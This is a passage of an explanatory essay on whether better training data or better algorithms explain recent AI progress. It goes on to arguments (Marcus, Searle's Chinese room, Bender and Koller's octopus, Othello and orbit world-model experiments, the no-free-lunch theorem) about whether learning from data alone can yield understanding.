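But more text was available, and these developers had used too little of it, like the image researchers who stayed with a million photographs. They had followed earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by giving Chinchilla the same compute as Gopher, an earlier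 DeepMind model, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

A lower loss often means a more capable model, as Chinchilla's exam results suggest. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained on the same text several times and others on paraphrases. On every benchmark in the study, the scores of all the models fell on one curve when plotted against loss, so knowing a model's loss was enough to predict its score.

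Still, this relationship is between how well small models predict text and how well they do on particular tests. We can infer little from it about whether a model could learn an unfamiliar job or keep forming new memories. As N and D grow without limit, the loss in the formula approaches E, the loss of a perfect predictor of the kind of text in the collection. The scaling law can't show whether a perfect predictor of web text would be generally intelligent.

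The law also counts all tokens equally. A billion tokens of spam add as much to D as a billion tokens of textbooks, although training on one instead of the other would change the constants. The law therefore covers only the quantity of data, while much of developers' work on data since 2020 has concerned quality and coverage.

### A bet on the datasets

Beren, an AI researcher who blogs under his first name, thinks forecasters have largely overlooked this work on data. They usually divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything compute doesn't explain. He would count data separately from both, and argues that it accounts for a large part of the supposed algorithmic progress.

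Beren's main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. He says that they have practically the same architecture and training setup but that Qwen3 is vastly better, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to the training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on uncurated web pages, which happened to include some mathematics and code. Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, chosen to teach the skills that people test. Beren likens this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, which many psychologists attribute to changes in schooling and surroundings. He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but no one measures that skill.

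He also cites AI companies' spending on data. The data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year when he wrote, and he believed most of it came from the big AI companies. Those companies spend much more on compute, but he thought their spending on data might be growing about as fast.

The Qwen3 comparison can't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's collection was bigger as well as better, and training on more text takes more compute. Beren knew that released models differ in too many ways at once, so he proposed training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute each time, to see where the improvement comes from. He said he would bet on the datasets.

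### Patel and Han's grid

Patel and Han published an experiment very close to this in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published model recipe (the architecture, the procedure for adjusting the parameters, the starting values and other settings) and a public text collection. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2 and the 2025 one was OLMo-2. The 2019 collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection was UltraFineWeb, which starts from a much broader scrape of the web and uses a trained program to keep the useful pages.

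They then crossed recipes with collections, so that, for example, a model built with GPT-2's recipe could train on text from 2025. Compute budgets ran from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they varied model size to find the best split between parameters and text for that combination. Every model used the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and could read 2,048 tokens at a time. They also tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

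Patel and Han could not use loss to compare models trained on different collections, because some collections are easier to predict than others. Instead, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. To turn scores into compute multipliers, they found how little compute an improved recipe or collection needed to match the score of its 2019 counterpart.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data contributed a factor of 12.0, or 1.51× a year, and better recipes a factor of 3.7, or 1.24× a year. At this small scale, data contributed more than recipes, as Beren had bet.

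But the two gains don't multiply. Twelve times 3.7 is about 44, but when Patel and Han compared the 2025 recipe on 2025 data directly with the 2019 pair, they measured a joint gain of 1.57 a year, or only about 15 over six years. If both separate figures start from the 2019 pair, the split depends on which is switched first. Switching the data first credits data with 12 and recipes with about 1.25, while switching the recipe first credits recipes with 3.7 and data with about 4. Data gets the larger share in either order.

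Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They trained one model for each of the 49 combinations at a budget of 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and the sum of a recipe effect and a collection effect explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. This is consistent with the shortfall, because effects that roughly add up in test scores at a single budget need not correspond to compute multipliers that can be multiplied together.

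One of the odd results is that The Pile, a well-known collection from 2020, did much worse than OpenWebText from the year before. Patel and Han think the test explains this. The Pile combines 22 sources, including patents, medical papers, computer code and parliamentary debates, but the OLMES questions are written in ordinary English web prose. They expect The Pile to overtake OpenWebText in bigger runs, if only because OpenWebText is so small. A test of programming or legal knowledge might have ranked the collections differently.

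The authors acknowledge that their experiment was small. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 30,000 times their largest compute budget, and they expect data quality to matter less in large models. Junk text crowds out useful text in a small model because its capacity is limited, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to reread it dozens of times, which works worse than reading a larger collection of lower average quality.

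They also warn against concluding that research on models hardly mattered. Much of it let developers train at sizes where training had previously become unstable, run out of memory or taken far too long, and was never meant to save compute at a given size. A method that makes a run on 100,000 chips possible may show no gain in a run that fits on a few. Their comparison is least able to detect this kind of progress, which may be the most important.

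Patel and Han also caution that developers can't repeat the gain from better selection indefinitely, whatever the total size of the text stock turns out to be. Most of the collections they tested are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, and the best pages in a fixed archive eventually run out. They did not test newly written expert material or synthetic data, so their factor of 12 mostly measures better selection.

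### The gains that grow with scale

Most earlier estimates attributed recent progress mainly to algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, analyzed 231 models and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the Transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of progress, and the switch to Hoffmann's split between parameters and training text was equivalent to another 8 to 16 months.

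The researchers couldn't directly observe algorithms getting better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that estimates of this kind usually credit algorithms with any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, much as economists credit technology with the growth that labour and capital don't explain. Gains from a better-filtered training set would therefore be counted as algorithmic too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* has since acknowledged that most of what people call algorithmic progress might really be better data. It also raises the possibility that much of the measured gain comes from a few changes whose benefit grows with compute.

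Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found good evidence for the second possibility. They put Ho and colleagues' estimate of the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times and tried to reproduce it in experiments. They started with a small, modern Transformer and replaced its newer parts with older ones, one at a time, measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements made little difference. All their experiments of this kind together accounted for a factor of less than ten.

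They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the usual kind of language network before 2017, which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary. The Transformer needed about 6 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3, a high loss that even tiny models can reach, and 26 times less to reach 4.4. Its loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows with the size of the training run.

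Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the much larger runs that leading developers could afford. They added the switch from Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's, along with some figures from other papers. Together, the algorithms they identified accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain overall. Improvements that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. Because these gains multiply, they calculated shares from logarithms, which put the scale-dependent improvements at 89 percent of the identified gain. The remaining factor of 3.2 was unexplained, and they thought it might come from data selection, better tokenizers or many small innovations.

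These totals are much less certain than they look. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers roughly a millionfold increase in compute. A revised version of the paper lowers the total from 6,930 to about 3,360, which would leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained. In one check, changing the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction gave totals from 485 to 35,860. In every version, though, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured gain.

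Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar view with a model of 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5, but he estimated the Transformer's advantage at large scale as a factor of 10 to 50, based on the literature rather than his own runs. He too treated data as fixed.

### Why the two results hardly conflict

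Patel and Han found that data contributed more than three times as much as recipes. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the progress to two changes in method. They mostly measured different things, so they could both be right.

Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, so their period excludes the switch to Transformers, the largest gain in the other study. They also gave every combination its best split between parameters and text, which removes the second-largest gain. Their factor of 3.7 covers only the remaining gains, on which the two studies roughly agree. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older parts back into a modern Transformer at once, it needed only 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.43 times they had expected from multiplying the four separate effects. Patel and Han's joint figure fell short in the same way, so there is good reason to distrust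 any total made by multiplying separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on C4, so their comparison could not show any gains from better data. They had a good reason to keep the data fixed. Loss depends on the test text as well as the model, so a model trained on textbooks may predict random web pages worse than one trained on random web pages, and still be far better at physics. Researchers who measure progress by loss on a fixed collection can therefore miss most of what better data has done, or even count it as a decline.

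Test scores have the opposite problem. They pick up gains from data, but they also rise when the data looks more like the test. Some of the factor of 12 may reflect datasets that became more like exam questions and less like the web. That is real progress for someone who wants a model to answer such questions, but it is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the same filtering may have made the models worse at things that OLMES doesn't cover.

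The second of the two scale-dependent changes is also hard to classify. Gundlach and colleagues count the switch to Hoffmann's split as an algorithmic gain of nearly a factor of ten at 2025 compute levels. In practice, the switch meant training smaller models on much more text, so a supporter of the bottleneck claim could fairly count it as a gain from data. A critic could reply that the text was already available and the new idea was to use it. Both positions are defensible, but the choice between them considerably changes the totals for data and algorithms.

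Testing combinations of recipes and data at a much larger scale would give better evidence, but no larger repeat of Patel and Han's experiment seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The closest available comparison varies only the data. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Li and coauthors compared training collections in 2024 at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, up to a thousand times Patel and Han's largest budget. They claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for their own collection, while most of the common web collections were within a factor of three of one another. So large gains from data don't seem to be confined to very small models, although switching between common collections matters less than switching to the best one.

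### What Beren's readers replied

The person who reposted Beren's essay on a discussion forum cited a paper by Gundlach and colleagues in support of it. Readers objected that the paper was evidence against the essay. One of them noted that, on a naive reading, the paper attributed at most a threefold gain to data over eleven years, but added that a study based on loss was likely to miss gains from data.

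Alex Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, then rejected both readings, saying that he and his colleagues had not claimed that data filled the remaining gap or that their figures explained improvements in what models can do. After his comment, the person who had reposted the essay added a note admitting the misreading. Fogelson thinks many specific changes have led to many specific improvements, and "it's hard to count those up using the same units." That seems right, and it applies to Beren's claim as much as to the claims he was criticising, because no one can check whether most progress comes from data without a unit for measuring progress.

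Another reply accepted that data mattered but disputed Beren's conclusion that general intelligence would arrive somewhat later than he had expected. Beren reasoned that if companies must pay experts to write out examples for every skill, their models still lack the core ability to learn that a general intelligence would have. He also thought that covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive. The reader saw the same activity as a repeatable economic process in which companies find a valuable skill that the models lack, build training data for it, and include it in the next model. The reader argued that this process might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if the models still learned far less efficiently than people. Models might also begin to pick up new skills with less and less extra training, as when Claude improved at playing Pokémon without having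 trained on it.

They disagree about how far training on one set of skills carries over to others. If it carries over well, companies may need to cover only a fraction of human skills. Otherwise they must cover nearly all of them, and some will change before anyone has finished. The reader wanted to see this measured but pointed out that companies disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a skill is new to a model.

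### Evidence from the leading companies

The experiments so far concern pre-training, while many of the gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from ordinary models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as using ten times the pre-training compute. It isn't obvious whether to count this gain as data or as algorithmic progress. Beren lists reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers among the few large algorithmic advances of recent years, but says it depends heavily on the datasets. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes it as a way of making data, since the attempts that pass the check become examples for the model to learn from.

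Patel also makes an indirect argument that data is the main driver of progress at the leading companies, whose methods and data are mostly secret. He cites an Epoch AI finding that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can collect data from a closed model by asking it millions of questions and training on the answers, which is called distillation. It can't learn the company's training settings or small architectural improvements this way. If those secrets were driving progress, Patel argues, catching up should be harder than it is.

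But the answers a competitor collects reflect everything that went into the closed model. Suppose a company found a new training method that made its model much better at mathematics. A competitor who trained on the model's improved solutions would get much of the benefit without learning the method. The lag would be just as short even though the original advance came from an algorithm, so distillation may explain how capabilities spread without explaining where they came from.

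Open developers may also catch up through methods of their own. Josephson's example is DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China whose final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. Josephson credits architectural changes, lower-precision arithmetic and other improvements, and says the most important of them work best at large scale. He did not try to separate their effect from that of differences in the training text.

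## Can a system that learns only from data understand anything?

More and better data has raised models' scores. Gary Marcus objected in 2016 that such gains could continue for years without producing understanding. Others have made stronger claims on philosophical grounds. John Searle argued that running a program can never be enough for understanding, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. If correct, all three arguments would count against the claim that big data alone can produce general machine intelligence, but for different reasons.

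### Marcus's argument from thin data

Marcus began by arguing that the AI systems of 2016 performed well where they had plenty of data and poorly where they had little. Speech recognition worked well for white men speaking their native language in a quiet room, but less well for women, children, non-native speakers and anyone in a noisy room. A Google program that wrote captions for photographs could recognize a dog catching a Frisbee, but it described a street sign covered in stickers as a refrigerator with food in it.

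He then argued that there will always be cases with little data. No finite collection of sentences can include every possible one, because there are infinitely many. Google's driverless cars learned to recognize leaves only in late 2015, and there were many other things like leaves. DeepMind's Atari player chose between eighteen actions and could replay a game any number of times, but a household robot has far more choices and can't be allowed to make a mistake like putting the cat in the dishwasher even once.

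People can cope with unfamiliar situations. A driver who has rarely seen a parade still knows to wait when the road is full of people. Marcus's explanation was that people have mental models of the world. They keep track of individual objects, they know roughly what other people want, and they know that water stays in an upright cup without simulating every molecule. He thought that the new systems had no such models and were "just memorizing things". If so, more data would make more situations familiar to these systems, but there would always be unfamiliar ones that they couldn't handle.

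Marcus's argument counts only against the sufficiency claim. The gaps in coverage he described, if anything, support the bottleneck claim. He did not think the problems were insoluble, and he wanted researchers to go back to psychology to find out how people handle them.

The weak point in his second step is that whether a case is thin depends on what else the system has learned. Parades are rare in driving videos, but the web text used to pre-train a model includes thousands of descriptions of them. This is probably part of why machines can now do some things he thought were far off, such as summarizing an article. But some thin cases are much closer to the familiar ones than a parade is. Saba points out in *Did We Just Replace the ‘Knowledge Bottleneck’ With a ‘Data Bottleneck’?* that an attacker can often make a classifier give any answer by changing a single pixel. Training on another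 million ordinary photographs may not do much to prevent this.

His last step, which matters most, is a claim about what happens inside these systems. It was a reasonable guess in 2016, when few people had looked inside them. If training on data can produce models of objects, then the contrast between people who have models and machines that memorize does not hold.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't because the program had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story, a view Searle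 called "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which other shapes. He gets so good at following them that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same program does nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

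Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets this out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version. He argued that programs are purely formal, because they handle symbols by their shape, and that minds have contents, because thoughts are about things. He used the Chinese room as evidence that handling symbols by shape is not enough to give them content, and concluded that a program is not enough for a mind.

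The systems reply is an objection to the second premise of the short version. Searle is only one part of the system that runs the program, which also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the whole system understands it. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

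That answer is weaker than it looks. The philosopher David Cole pointed out that if someone asked the man in Chinese how tall he is or what he had for breakfast, the reply wouldn't give Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands Chinese, it is someone with different memories and opinions, whom the running program has created. This is the virtual mind reply, and it disputes the first premise. A supporter of strong AI need only claim that running the program creates understanding somewhere, not that whoever runs it comes to understand. Searle can reliably report that he understands nothing, but his report is little evidence about whether anyone else does.

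Searle complained that his critics were assuming what they had to prove, since the only reason to think anyone in the room understands Chinese is that the answers are good. He has a point, because the reply gives no independent reason to believe in the second mind, though it does show that his conclusion doesn't follow.

Other critics accept that an isolated program understands nothing but deny that this is true of every computer. According to the robot reply, a computer with cameras and arms could learn what a hamburger is much as a child does, by seeing and handling one. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a camera and a mind, which wouldn't rule out other kinds. Margaret Boden and David Chalmers reject the claim that programs are purely formal. They argue that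 a program printed on paper is purely formal, but a computer running one is a physical machine in which some events cause others, as they do in a brain.

Searle's argument has little to do with data, because it applies to any program, whether someone wrote its rules by hand, as Schank's group did, or a training procedure found them in a trillion words. It would also apply to the machine that Marcus wanted, with its models of objects and other minds. If Searle is right, neither better methods nor more data would produce understanding, so the Chinese room is not a reason to prefer better methods over more data.

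A language model's statements about itself are weak evidence of whether it understands anything. In 2024, ChatGPT said that it understood English words, but when asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it said that it didn't truly understand meaning in the human sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this inconsistency as a sign that such systems are "not there yet". But both answers may reflect the many discussions of Searle in the model's training data and the way its developers trained it to describe itself.

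### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made an argument that is about data. They call any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, "form". Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language. In their notation, it is a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to convey, such as getting someone to open a window. To understand is to recover i from e. Their argument then runs as follows:

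1. Meaning links form to something outside language.
2. A language model trains only on form.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to learn the link.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning, however much text it has.

They illustrate the third premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

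The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are, but it has seen B answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", and the same reply satisfies A. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't offer anything useful, which would expose it if A survived the attack.

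Searle's room always gives perfect answers, whereas Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test, regardless of what passing would prove. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear question.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but they aren't a fair test of the prediction because developers train them on pictures, people's ratings and tasks with automatic checks, as well as on text. Bender and Koller explicitly allow that a system could learn some meaning from these additional kinds of data. Their argument applies to pre-training on text, and few people now use a model that has had no other training.

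Even for pre-training, the second premise is weaker than it seems. Bender and Koller discuss a model that trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then has to predict a new program's output. They call the test ridiculous because nothing in the training data shows programs running. Colleagues pointed out that much of this code includes unit tests, which specify what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller answered that the learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognize them. That seems wrong. If a test specifies that a function given 3 should return 9, a model that has to predict the "9" gets useful practice at working out what the function does, without being told that it is reading a test. Web text contains a lot of similar material, such as cooking instructions followed by readers' results and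 arithmetic exercises with answers.

Some philosophers would reject the first premise, at least in part, because they think a word gets some of its meaning from its connections to other words and ideas. Most people who can use the word "electron", for example, learned it entirely from talk and text. Bender and Koller reply that this leaves out the purpose of language, which is to communicate with another person. Both sides may be describing real parts of meaning, and a learner could grasp a lot of one part and little of the other.

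Experiments can test only the third premise. Bender and Koller argue that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that the octopus can only memorize. It might instead infer something about the islands from patterns in the messages, because the islands shaped the messages.

In one passage, Bender and Koller also seem to make their conclusion too hard to refute. By 2018, researchers had built translation programs from separate collections of text in two languages, with no examples of translation. Bender and Koller write that if such programs became as good as ordinary ones, it might follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That position is coherent, but if we draw the same conclusion about every task a text-only system masters, no result could count against their argument.

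### Chomsky and Norvig on prediction

A related dispute is whether we can learn anything about how language works from a program that predicts it well. At an MIT symposium in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky said that work on statistical models of language had produced some successes and many failures, and that its idea of success was new in the history of science: "It interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data." Peter Norvig, who co-wrote "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", quoted the remark from the transcript and answered him at length in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011).

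Chomsky had put the point more vividly in a lecture the previous October, which Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* partly transcribes. He imagined replacing a physics department with endless video of whatever happens outside the window and a big computer to find statistical patterns in it. The computer might well predict what will happen outside the window next better than any physicist could, but nobody would call it physics.

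Norvig agreed that engineering success is not the goal of science, but he thought it showed that something was working right, and so was evidence, though not proof, of a scientifically successful model. He also thought that science needs both facts and theories, and that Chomsky had gone much too far towards theory.

They were partly talking about different things. Chomsky wanted an explanation that a person can read and learn from, and a billion parameters don't provide one even if they predict perfectly. That matters for whether language models are good linguistics, but not for what they can do. But with his window example he also made a claim about machines, that one could predict very well without having found the laws behind what it predicts. Researchers have since tested this claim on systems whose laws they already knew.

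### A model that only read moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, put a model in almost exactly the octopus's position. They used the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change color. The legal moves therefore depend on the colors of discs all over the board, which keep changing.

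The researchers generated 20 million games by picking legal moves at random and trained an eight-layer Transformer to predict the next move. The training data contained only lists of moves, with each move represented by an arbitrary token standing for a square. They didn't give the model a board, the rules, or the fact that there were two colors. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time on the excluded games.

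They then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They used probes, which are small extra networks trained to read some fact from another network's internal activity. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty and were wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained copy of the model.

A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the model's internal activity until the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite color. They then checked whether the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. These results show that the model was using something very like a board to choose its moves.

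Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that the model's representation of the board was simpler than it had seemed. The first study's simplest probes had done badly because they tested for black and white discs. The model mostly represented which discs belonged to the player about to move, and a simple probe for that was right about 99 percent of the time.

Training on form can therefore produce a usable model of what the form describes. This is direct evidence against Marcus's view that such systems only memorize, and against the idea that the octopus would have nothing else to rely on. The evidence is limited, though, because an Othello board follows exactly from the list of moves, and 20 million error-free games is a very large amount of data about one simple world. The islanders' messages contain much less information about their island, and some are wrong.

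Bender and Koller could also say that the link to real boards came from the researchers, who knew which square was which. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, face the same objection, though their evidence is much richer. They found that a simple probe could estimate the latitude and longitude of places around the world from the activity of Llama 2, which was trained on text. The estimates accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in location. The model had something like a map in it, but whether that map is about the Earth is still open to argument, because the model has never seen the Earth.

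### Orbits without gravity

Later experiments that tested the quality of such internal models were less encouraging. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The models gave valid directions nearly every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them running impossibly over others. Closing 1 percent of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. This is close to what Marcus described, since the model did very well on ordinary trips but much worse on detours that a taxi driver would handle easily.

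In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) then ran something close to Chomsky's thought experiment, with planets instead of the view from a window. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies grows with their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. They then trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions it had not trained on.

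If the model had learned Newton's law, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict the forces. So the researchers trained it further on a few examples that paired orbits with forces, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. The formulas were complicated and wrong, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another. When the researchers gave the same procedure the true masses and positions instead, it recovered Newton's law.

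They ran a similar test on Othello models. After a little extra training to draw the board, the models often drew a wrong board on which the same moves were legal. This fits the earlier studies better than it first appears, because the two methods test different things. A probe trained on many examples can show that information about the board is present. The newer test shows what information a model relies on when it has few examples, which was often just enough to predict the next move.

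The orbit result is easy to overstate, because the model's task didn't require forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and someone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict its position very well. The advantage of Newton's law is that it also applies to problems Kepler's ellipses don't cover, such as the path of a falling apple or a spacecraft. A model that only has to continue orbits would gain little from learning Newton's law.

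*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence for this reading. The researchers made small changes to the training method. Their model predicted positions as continuous numbers instead of choosing from a list of small regions of space, and it trained on slightly noisy histories so that its errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When the researchers also restricted it to the last few positions of each planet, it could no longer fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit and had to compute how the planet's motion was changing from moment to moment. They found Newtonian forces represented inside this version of the model.

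The same kind of data led to a Keplerian or a Newtonian model depending on the method. This counts against the plainest form of the claim that data alone is sufficient, since more orbits would not obviously have helped the first model. But the changes to the method were small and general, not physics written in by hand, so the result also casts doubt on the view that learning from data can find only surface patterns. The researchers did know which law they were hoping to find, and choosing the right restriction is much harder when nobody knows the answer yet.

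### What a forecast needs to know

Whether a system understands is a different question from whether it can do everything that understanding lets people do, and the arguments above bear on the two questions very unevenly.

Searle's argument is only about understanding, since he grants that the room's Chinese is flawless. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of general intelligence requires a system to outperform professionals at their work and doesn't mention understanding. A machine could meet that definition while understanding, in Searle's sense, no more than an adding machine does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem for his view. If machines came to use language as well as people in every situation, no test could detect the "real" understanding they lacked, and that understanding would make no difference to anything we use language for.

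Marcus's argument and half of Bender and Koller's are about the second question, because they predict observable failures. On the evidence so far, they were wrong that a system trained on text or moves only memorizes patterns. Marcus was right that a system can do extremely well on familiar cases and still fail on slightly unfamiliar ones, as the taxi models did. The experiments with Othello and planets don't show how often this will happen to much larger models trained on far more varied data.

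Marcus said in 2016 that nobody would trust Google Translate with a legal document. A law firm deciding whether to do so today needs to know how often it mistranslates unusual clauses. Even if Searle's argument is sound, it gives the firm no reason to expect any mistakes.

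## Are there proofs that data alone is not enough?

No later model could overturn a valid proof that learning from data can't produce general intelligence. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published what they regard as such a proof. Two other theorems, one about learning in general and one about cause and effect, also limit what can be learned from data. Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics of those two theorems, but people disagree about whether the problem in each is the one AI developers face.

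### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert proved that no learning algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For yes-or-no questions, every algorithm's average accuracy is 50 percent on examples it hasn't seen, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*.

The precise version starts with a finite set of N possible inputs. There are 2^N ways to label all of them "yes" or "no", and each way is called a world. A learner sees the labels of some inputs and predicts the rest. Averaged equally over all worlds, exactly half of its predictions are right, whatever method it uses and however many labels it has seen.

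Suppose mushrooms differ only in whether the cap is red or brown and whether it has spots. That makes four kinds, and 16 possible worlds in which each kind is either poisonous or edible. A forager learns that both red kinds are poisonous and that the spotted brown kind is edible. Two of the 16 worlds fit this evidence, and the plain brown kind is edible in one and poisonous in the other. Most people would guess that it is edible, but a forager who always bets against the pattern would be right just as often. If the forager knows only two kinds, four worlds remain, and any pair of guesses about the other two kinds is completely right in one world, half right in two and completely wrong in one, which again averages to half.

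More data doesn't help in a world picked at random, because the labels are unrelated and even a million known labels carry no information about the next one.

In another version of the theorem, which involves no averaging, for every learner there is some problem on which it very probably does badly although another learner solves it perfectly. Both versions rule out a learner that does well on every problem without assuming anything. The first forager assumed that one simple feature determines what is poisonous. Researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias, and every learning program has some. AlexNet, for example, applied the same small filters all over a photograph, which makes sense only if a cat's ear looks much the same in one corner as in another.

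People often cite the theorem to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. Goldblum and colleagues reply that the theorem gives every world equal weight, and that nearly all of those worlds are noise. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of bits. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and at most about one in a thousand can be shortened by 11 bits or more. Real data is much more compressible. When the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets, most of the labels shrank to well below their original size, which would be almost impossible if they were random.

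They also proved a theorem of their own that explains why noise is hopeless. Suppose someone gives n examples random labels, choosing from C different labels. Then, leaving out some small terms, every classifier almost certainly has a loss of at least

ln C − (K/n) × ln 2

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the classifier. With two labels, ln C is 0.693, the loss of someone who answers "50 percent" every time. A classifier 100,000 bits long could lower the loss on a million random labels to about 0.624 at best, by in effect memorizing a tenth of them. On a billion random labels it would gain practically nothing.

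If real data is mostly simple, a learner biased toward simple patterns might do well in many fields. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of data tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into a small picture, with one pixel per column, and trained an image-recognition network on the pictures. Neighbouring pixels had no special connection, so the network's design for photographs was no help. It still predicted well, and its bias toward simple rules accounted for almost all of its success. Even an untrained GPT-2, with random parameters, was far more likely to produce a repetitive sequence such as 0, 1, 0, 1 than an irregular one.

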